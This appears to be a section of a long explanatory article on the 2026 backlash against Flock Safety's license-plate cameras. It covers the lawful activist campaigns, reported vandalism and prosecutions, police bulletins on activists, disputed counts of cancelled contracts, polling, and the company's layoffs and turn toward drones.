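
### The lawful campaign

Most opponents of the cameras have stayed within the law. Will Freeman started the DeFlock map in 2024 to show how common plate readers had become. Flock sent him a cease-and-desist letter claiming that the name diluted its trademark. Freeman got legal help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation and refused to change the name. He had a good case, because US trademark law exempts noncommercial criticism from dilution claims.

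Freeman has since toned down the website's language, replacing "You're being tracked!" with a description of the site as an open source project that maps plate readers. He said in 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* that he tries to stay neutral and let people reach their own conclusions. Many local groups and social media accounts also use the DeFlock name, some without his permission.

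The map shows where the cameras are, but residents usually need public records to learn who has searched the camera data. Records requests exposed the outside searches in Mountain View and the sales demonstrations in Dunwoody. In Cleveland, journalists obtained logs showing 160 immigration-related searches in about a month, according to Truthout's *Resistance to Flock Cameras and Police Surveillance Is Exploding*. City officials had assured residents months earlier that safeguards would prevent such searches.

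Opponents then take their findings to council meetings, with mixed results. In Asheville, North Carolina, residents waited hours to speak in May 2026 and chanted "Shame!" as the council voted 6–1 for a police surveillance center. The city planned to use Axon, and one councilmember told residents that the city might eventually replace its 11 Flock cameras with a single plate reader. Patrick Conant, who founded a local transparency group, said people gathered outside afterward to plan next steps, including how to vote out the center's supporters.

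The council of Bandera, a small town in Texas, voted 3–2 to end its contract after months of debate. A member who supported the cameras responded by proposing a ban on cell phones, the internet and nearly all other technology. He presumably meant that opponents already carry devices that track them. Unlike a phone, which people can leave at home, a plate reader records every car that drives past it.

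DeFlock's national week of action, from August 16 to 22, 2026, included marches, town halls and scavenger hunts for cameras. Organizers said more than 25,000 people registered, but that doesn't show how many took part. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told Anderson that he had seen nothing like the campaign in more than 20 years as a privacy advocate, and that opposition came from the left, the center and Trump's supporters.

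Brady O'Rourke protests alone in Crystal, Minnesota, a few miles from Plymouth. A few times a week he walks to a busy street near his house and blocks a Flock camera's view with a yellow sign on a long pole. The sign advertises a local campaign website. Some drivers wave or honk. "I don't want to pay to be surveilled," he told Anderson. He doesn't damage the camera, and it can record traffic again as soon as he lowers the sign.

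Protesters also followed Langley to TechCrunch Disrupt, a technology conference, in October. He said Flock would "fire" a customer that knowingly broke the law (Constantin, 2026, *Flock's CEO says it has never dropped a police customer over abuse*). Yet Flock had admitted in 2025 that some out-of-state officers broke Illinois's search rules after promising to follow them. Some may have misunderstood the promise, but it is hard to believe they all did.

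### The Ring advertisement

Many Americans first heard of Flock because of a February 2026 Super Bowl advertisement by Ring, a doorbell-camera company. The ad promoted a feature that uses AI to search neighbors' cameras for a lost dog, and many viewers realized that similar technology could search for people.

The advertisement drew attention to a partnership that Ring and Flock had announced the previous October. The partnership would have let police using Flock's software ask nearby Ring owners for footage, which the owners could refuse to provide. The dog-finding feature was separate, but together they suggested a network that covered both public roads and front doors.

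The companies canceled the partnership within days, before it had started, saying the work would take more time and resources than expected. BGR instead linked the cancellation to the advertisement, which it said had prompted a boycott. The timing strongly suggests that the backlash mattered, though the companies' explanation may be partly true.

### How much damage?

By August 2026, Anderson's review of local news reports had found vandalism of Flock cameras in at least 36 states, up from five in Merchant's report. A state counts if even one camera was damaged there, so the figure doesn't measure how much vandalism there was. Reporters had also started looking for such incidents. Around the same time, 404 Media put the number of known incidents at a few dozen, and Flock said it had seen "few reports of vandalism".

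Freeman said vandalism "wasn't much of a thing" until about a month before he spoke to 404 Media that summer, and he blamed social media for making it popular. The Oregon and Virginia incidents date from 2025, so he was wrong about when it began, but he may be right that it increased sharply that summer. FOX 4's *Flock camera damaged in North Oak Cliff* reported that Dallas police had seen a surge since early 2026. Its example was a camera lying on its side at an intersection, but the station didn't know who or what had tipped it over, and some damaged cameras may have been hit by bad drivers.

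Washington Examiner's *Leftist vandals bent on destroying Flock cameras that pose ‘danger for radicals’* (2026) describes posts on anarchist websites in which anonymous activists took credit for attacks. One was on behalf of a group that said it had disabled more than 75 cameras in the San Francisco Bay Area in one month. That would be over three times the 23 cameras in the incidents from Merchant's five states. The group had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and Flock has a commercial reason to play the problem down.

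The posts show that some of the people encouraging the damage are on the far left and object to policing itself. One post described removing cameras as a way to prepare for riots. But the posts don't show who damaged most of the cameras. One of the police bulletins 404 Media obtained says a neo-Nazi group also tried to recruit people to sabotage them. The group later lost momentum, and the bulletin doesn't say that the group damaged any cameras.

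### Arrests and an Ohio grand jury

The best-known defendant is an Air Force engineer in Virginia. Carscoops' *Air Force Engineer Allegedly Cut Down 13 Flock Cameras* (2026) reported in July that he faced 13 felony counts, plus misdemeanors, over cameras destroyed between April and October 2025. He argues that the cameras violate his and others' Fourth Amendment rights (Hughes, 2026, *Air Force Engineer Took Down 13 Flock Cameras*).

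This is much like the plaintiffs' argument in Norfolk, but it is unlikely to help him in a criminal trial. Even if a court decided that police need a warrant to use the cameras, people generally have no right to destroy equipment because they believe the government is using it illegally. They can instead sue, or ask a judge to exclude evidence from the cameras if police use it against them.

In July 2026, sheriff's deputies in Monterey County, California, arrested a man they said had traveled there to vandalize several cameras, causing thousands of dollars in damage (Raymondo (2026), in *Pismo Beach man arrested for damaging Flock Safety cameras in Monterey County*). *Va. Deputy Exchanges Gunfire With Suspect Accused of Torching Flock Cameras* (2026) reports that police accuse a New York man of setting several cameras on fire in Page County, Virginia, in August and firing a rifle at a deputy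 who was pursuing him.

In Clermont County, Ohio, by contrast, a grand jury declined to indict a man accused of taking down a camera in Union Township. Police arrested him on July 30, six weeks after the alleged act. Prosecutors charged him with vandalism and theft, both felonies of the lowest degree, because the damage exceeded $1,000. Channel 999's *Grand Jury Declines Felony Charges For Flock Camera Vandalism* (2026) reports that the grand jury declined the charges even though investigators had footage from several cameras, including some of Flock's, and transaction data from a store rewards account.

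WCPO's *Federal charges dropped for man accused of vandalizing Flock camera* found no reason for the dismissal in the court records, and the man's name wasn't on the county's list of people indicted. The charges were brought under state law, so the headline is wrong to call them federal. The court dismissed them without prejudice, so prosecutors could refile them or file lesser ones.

Grand juries deliberate in secret, so the jurors' reasons are not public. The decision may be a sign that ordinary people sympathize with the vandals, as opponents could argue, or the jurors may have doubted the identification or the estimate of the damage. An indictment in Ohio requires votes from seven of the nine grand jurors, so three could have blocked it. One case is also weak evidence of what a jury in Virginia would do.

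Destroying cameras can also help Flock's argument. In both the Ohio and Monterey County cases, surveillance footage helped police identify a suspect, which gives departments another example of cameras helping to solve a crime.

It is also hard to tell whether the damage has ever persuaded a council to end its contract. Vandals damaged Bandera's eight cameras before the town ended its contract, and Eugene canceled its deal after people destroyed cameras there. But both places also had long public campaigns, and IBTimes UK credits Eugene's campaign for the cancellation. Mountain View, Flagstaff and Plymouth ended their contracts over privacy and trust.

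### Police bulletins about activists

Police intelligence units have been monitoring the campaign against Flock. 404 Media obtained bulletins, mostly from fusion centers, where local, state and federal agencies share information about threats. The bulletins describe anti-Flock posts on Instagram and TikTok and tell police to "increase patrols around ALPR". The journalist Dan Boguslaw had earlier published several other bulletins.

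Some of the warnings had a clear purpose. Police have good reason to read public posts in which people announce or encourage crimes, and a bulletin from Colorado described an Instagram user who posted daily videos of himself disabling cameras "until they're all gone". Another, from northern Florida, listed seven incidents of damaged or missing cameras in the state.

But the same Florida bulletin, dated July 28, noted that 11 cities in the state had signed up for DeFlock's week of action, which consisted of lawful events. An earlier bulletin claimed that the DeFlock movement encourages supporters to destroy cameras and cover their license plates. Freeman says that DeFlock has never called for either and that some of the posts came from accounts using its name without authorization.

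The bulletins don't show that police searched for activists' cars or disrupted any events. But an officer who reads about a town hall in a warning about sabotage may treat the people attending as suspects, and residents might stay away if they thought police were tracking who came. The fusion centers could have avoided much of this problem by limiting the bulletins to specific threats and leaving out the schedule of public meetings.

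Flock's spokesperson told 404 Media that damaging the cameras is illegal and "puts communities at risk", but that people have every right to make their voices heard. Freeman has distanced DeFlock from the vandalism without condemning the people responsible as strongly. He said the vandalism showed that people were upset about cameras installed without their knowledge or consent. He also said that DeFlock's own approach had worked, and that public pressure had led to the cancellation of over 100 contracts.

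### Langley and the "not organic" claim

Langley's attitude toward his opponents has changed repeatedly. In July 2026 he apologized for calling DeFlock "terroristic" the previous September. In August he called for a national "compromise" on the cameras, according to KOTA's *Flock Safety CEO calls for national ‘compromise’ amid camera sabotage* (2026). He told Anderson that the vandals were being "amped up" without understanding that they were committing a felony, and that people with concerns should go to their city councils.

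On October 25 he told a conference of police chiefs in Orlando that the opposition was "not real". Cox's *In Leaked Audio, Flock CEO Tells Cops Backlash to the Company Isn’t Real* (2026) quotes him saying that anonymous bots had driven the online criticism and that the protests involved "the same people with the same signs". He called this "not organic at all". He also said his wife had advised him never to apologize, though he admitted making "a lot of mistakes this summer".

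As evidence, Langley said that social media posts about Flock had fallen about 95% since July, including a 50% drop overnight after Ukraine bombed a Russian data center. Cox says the idea that such strikes significantly affected bots has been disproven. The fall since July isn't evidence of bots either, because online interest in most news stories fades within a few months. Some accounts criticizing Flock may well be fake, as in many political arguments, but Langley didn't estimate how many.

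DeFlock openly gives local groups talking points, which easily explains the similar signs without a hidden sponsor. Langley conceded that "inorganic activity has led to organic activity", which means at least some of the protesters are sincere. Cole (2026) replied in *It's not the bots, Flock* that the protests seemed "pretty real to me" and pointed to the communities that had canceled contracts and covered their cameras.

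Opponents also spoke at council meetings in Troy and Lakewood, which bots can't do. On November 16, three weeks after Langley's speech, San Diego's council voted unanimously to stop using Flock. *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a KPBS report that the local refugee-rights group PANA reposted, calls this a "stunning turnaround" because a majority had voted to continue the contract five months earlier.

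## How many places have ended contracts and what it has cost the company

Between 2021 and late August 2026, 214 cities and counties dropped Flock, according to Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, California. TechSpot (2026) reported that 165 of them left in 2026, including 90 in August, about four times as many as in July. The other 49 left from 2021 through 2025.

Other counts from the same month were much lower. Fortune gave 82, DeFlock at least 100, and Stateline more than 50 since January.

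### Why the counts differ

Secure Justice's *Flock Termination Tracker* is a public spreadsheet of cities, counties, sheriffs and institutions that have ended, suspended or declined to renew their contracts. A suspension qualifies whether or not the city eventually leaves. Lincoln Park, a suburb of Detroit, qualifies because it covered its cameras with plastic bags last fall while the council considered what to do. Stanwood also qualifies, although it switched its cameras back on after 11 months.

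Secure Justice dates each entry by the vote, the announcement or the news report, not by when the cameras stopped operating. In Denver the two dates were almost 11 months apart, so some of the 90 places the tracker lists as leaving in August probably still had working cameras in September. The tracker also counts "actions", so a city that suspended its cameras and later canceled could count twice.

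DeFlock's count also includes pauses, as well as cities that dropped other manufacturers' plate readers. This broader definition should have produced a higher number, so DeFlock probably found fewer of the cases or stopped counting earlier. Timing may also explain part of the gap with Fortune. Secure Justice counted only 75 departures from January through July, so a count of 82 from early August would have been close to its total for the year at that point.

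The number of places that had left for good by August was therefore probably somewhat below 214. The total has since grown, after votes in Plymouth, San Diego, Columbus and elsewhere. News organizations still haven't settled on a figure. In December, TechSpot's *Flock is cutting more than a quarter of its workforce* (2026) reported that "dozens" of cities and counties had canceled or switched off cameras since early 2025.

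Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, said in August that the trend had "gone parabolic!" and would produce a huge number if it continued for another year. August was an unusual month, with the Washington Post's investigation of officers who tracked women and DeFlock's week of protests, so its pace, equal to 1,080 departures a year, is a poor basis for a forecast.

### Ten new cities for each one lost

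Flock's spokesperson Courtney Terlecki replied that new city partnerships had outnumbered nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026. The company didn't disclose how many new customers it had added.

If "nonrenewals" meant all 165 departures, Flock would have signed about 1,650 new cities in eight months. That is hard to believe, because the company had cameras in more than 4,000 cities in 2024 and claims just over 6,000 communities now. Flock more likely counted only contracts that expired, and left out cities that quit early or suspended their cameras. With 40 nonrenewals, for example, it would have needed only 400 new cities, and the claim could be accurate while leaving out most of the departures.

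The number of cities is also a poor measure of revenue. Denver had 111 cameras and Plymouth had 16, so at the same price per camera, Flock would need about seven new contracts the size of Plymouth's to replace the revenue from Denver.

The 214 places that have left are still only about 4% of the communities Flock claims as customers, whether the total is 5,000 or 6,000. But Flock's total includes neighborhoods, while Secure Justice's list is mostly governments, so the share of cities and counties that have left is probably higher.

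Hofer also argues that each cancellation makes the network less useful to the remaining customers, because they have fewer cameras to search. This effect isn't visible in the national total yet. *Flock Safety to lay off 28% of workforce* (Wenk, 2026) gives more than 120,000 cameras in December, the same figure as in August. But the figure is rounded, so the network could have lost a few thousand cameras without changing it. A department that often searches a neighboring city's cameras would also notice if that city left, even if the national total stayed the same.

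### Who is leaving and who is staying

Places that have ended their contracts with Flock include Lansing, Michigan; Pflugerville, Texas; and conservative towns such as Lago Vista, Texas. Their complaints include cost, data sharing and police misuse.

Catherine Crump, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that concern had spread beyond privacy advocates because of certain uses of the system, citing the Texas search for a woman who had an abortion and reports that federal agents used the cameras to identify people at a gun show. The first mostly alarms liberals and the second mostly alarms conservatives, which may help explain why opposition has grown in both parties.

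Republican leaders are divided. Hawley is investigating the company, and Florida Governor Ron DeSantis criticized the technology after two officers in his state were arrested for allegedly misusing it. Trump has said he likes the cameras, according to TechRadar's *'I like them': Trump backs Flock license plate cameras*.

San Diego's city council reversed its position within a few months and voted to end its Flock contract. Councilman Stephen Whitburn, who had voted for the cameras several times, announced on October 13 that he no longer supported them. He still believed that they had helped solve crimes and that the city's police used them responsibly, but he said many people feared that the cameras were part of the Trump administration's immigration crackdown, according to KOGO News' *City Council Votes To End Flock Camera Contract* (2026).

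On October 21, a council committee voted unanimously to advance a proposal to cancel the contract (McWhinney, 2026, *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract*). KOGO News expected Whitburn's switch to produce a 5–4 majority in the full council, but the final vote on November 16 was unanimous. *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights* (Hindmon and Rusch, 2026) reports that several members had changed their positions as concerns about privacy and police abuse grew.

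San Diego's council ended a $2 million annual agreement for an unusually large system of 500 streetlight cameras, and the police chief said he would work to have it off within 24 hours. The headline of KOGO News' *City Votes To Turn Off 500 Flock Cameras* (2026) is slightly misleading, because Ubicquia provided the cameras and Flock provided the plate-reading technology. Flock therefore received only part of the $2 million.

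Many places, including Huntington, Dunwoody, Everett and Stanwood, have signed new contracts, stayed with Flock or restarted their cameras. But a city that keeps its contract isn't necessarily satisfied. In Newburgh, even a councilmember who disliked the cameras worried about the cost of canceling. Many other contracts haven't come up for renewal since the controversy began, so some of those cities may still leave.

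### What the polls found

In most of the polls, about half of respondents opposed the cameras. The largest was a YouGov survey of 20,000 people for the Washington Post, published in late August. In it, 46% opposed police plate readers and a smaller share supported them, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers* (2026).

Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026) has the most detail. Navigator, a Democratic-leaning polling project, surveyed 1,000 registered voters nationwide from September 10 to 14, with extra interviews among minority voters. Opposition to police use of Flock cameras led support by 23 points, with 17% unsure, which works out to about 53% against and 30% in favor.

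Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents told Navigator they were concerned about the cameras. "MAGA Republicans" were the only political group with more supporters than opponents, at 46% to 40%. Opposition ranged from 47% in the West to 60% in the Midwest, but a sample of this size includes only about 200 Midwesterners, so the Midwest figure could easily be off by seven points.

Navigator also found that 55% agreed fighting crime should not require "putting everyone under constant surveillance". This result is less informative than the answers to the question about police use, because few people would say they want constant surveillance.

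A survey reported in Police1's *Survey* (2026) found that 54% of respondents opposed plate readers, but nearly 60% favored keeping existing programs. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in eight opposed the technology but wanted to keep existing programs, so a council can't assume that everyone who dislikes the cameras wants them removed. Many respondents also said that more safeguards would increase their support.

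In Georgia, Flock's home state, an October poll for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution found 51% of voters opposed and 43% in favor. Wenk's account of the results refers to surveillance cameras used by law enforcement, which could include ordinary video cameras. *Georgia voters share thoughts on race for governor, US Senate and issues* (Sabetai and Minshew, 2026) describes the sample as 1,000 likely voters reached by telephone. More Democrats than Republicans were opposed, and *AJC poll* (Donastorg, 2026) found a wider party gap on this issue than on regulating AI.

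### The layoffs

Primack reports that investors valued Flock at $8.4 billion in April 2026. That was about 17 times its annual recurring revenue, which makes sense only if investors expected sales to keep growing quickly. The valuation predates the summer's cancellations, so it doesn't show what investors would pay now.

Flock had about 1,600 employees before it offered voluntary buyouts in October, which reduced its staff by 18%. On December 2 it announced layoffs. A notice to Georgia officials listed 391 job cuts among 1,409 employees, according to ABC News.

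An 18% cut from 1,600 employees would have left 1,312, not 1,409, but some people who had accepted buyouts may still have been on the payroll when Flock filed the notice. Depending on which figure is right, the company will have roughly 950 to 1,020 employees left, at least 36% fewer than before October.

Flock attributes its layoffs to slower growth than it expected in 2026. *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech* (DiRienzo, 2026) similarly reports that the company's leaders wanted to manage costs after growth slowed. Flock had already cut spending on software, travel and events. It did not specifically cite police misuse as a reason for the layoffs, and it has argued that much of the backlash comes from misunderstandings about how the technology works.

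The contracts Flock has lost are probably too small to explain such deep cuts by themselves. Raleigh pays about $75,000 a year and Troy $78,000, while Denver would have paid $333,000. If the average lost contract were worth $100,000 a year, the 214 departures would cost Flock about $21 million a year, or 4% of its recurring revenue. Even twice as many departures would cost it less than 9%.

The opposition may have hurt Flock more by preventing new sales than by ending contracts. Knox County's commission, for example, voted to remove about 143 existing cameras, which also blocked a planned expansion of 270. At the $3,000 per camera that Flock quoted Denver, the extra cameras would have brought in $810,000 a year, nearly twice as much as the existing ones. A count of terminations includes Knox County as one lost customer but leaves out the blocked expansion.

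Opposition therefore probably explains a substantial part of the slowdown, though nobody outside the company can say how much. Flock may also have hired for growth that would not have come even without the opposition. Monthly figures for new contracts and the share of revenue Flock keeps at renewal would help show how much opposition contributed, especially if sales fell sharply after July.

Flock's growth could also have slowed even if, as it claims, it gains ten cities for each one it loses. A company can keep gaining customers and still have too many employees if it planned for far more customers.

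### A turn toward drones

Flock Safety's *An Important Update on Our Team* describes a new focus on drones, "responsible LPR" (license plate readers) and community safety. Drones are the company's fastest-growing product line, but a product with few sales can grow quickly without bringing in much money.

Accounts of the reorganization differ. ABC News reports that Aerodome, the drone business, will operate as an independent brand with its own engineering team, but Primack reports that Flock is merging the drone team into its broader technology products team. Flock also plans products unrelated to crime, for what it calls "public good". It expects to release a new tool within weeks to combat misuse of its plate readers, but hasn't explained how the tool will work.

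Drones that police send to particular emergencies avoid the objection that plate readers record everyone. But a drone can film people in their backyards, so some residents may find it more intrusive than a plate reader. Distrust of Flock could hurt drone sales, as it delayed Dunwoody's purchase of the company's dispatch software.
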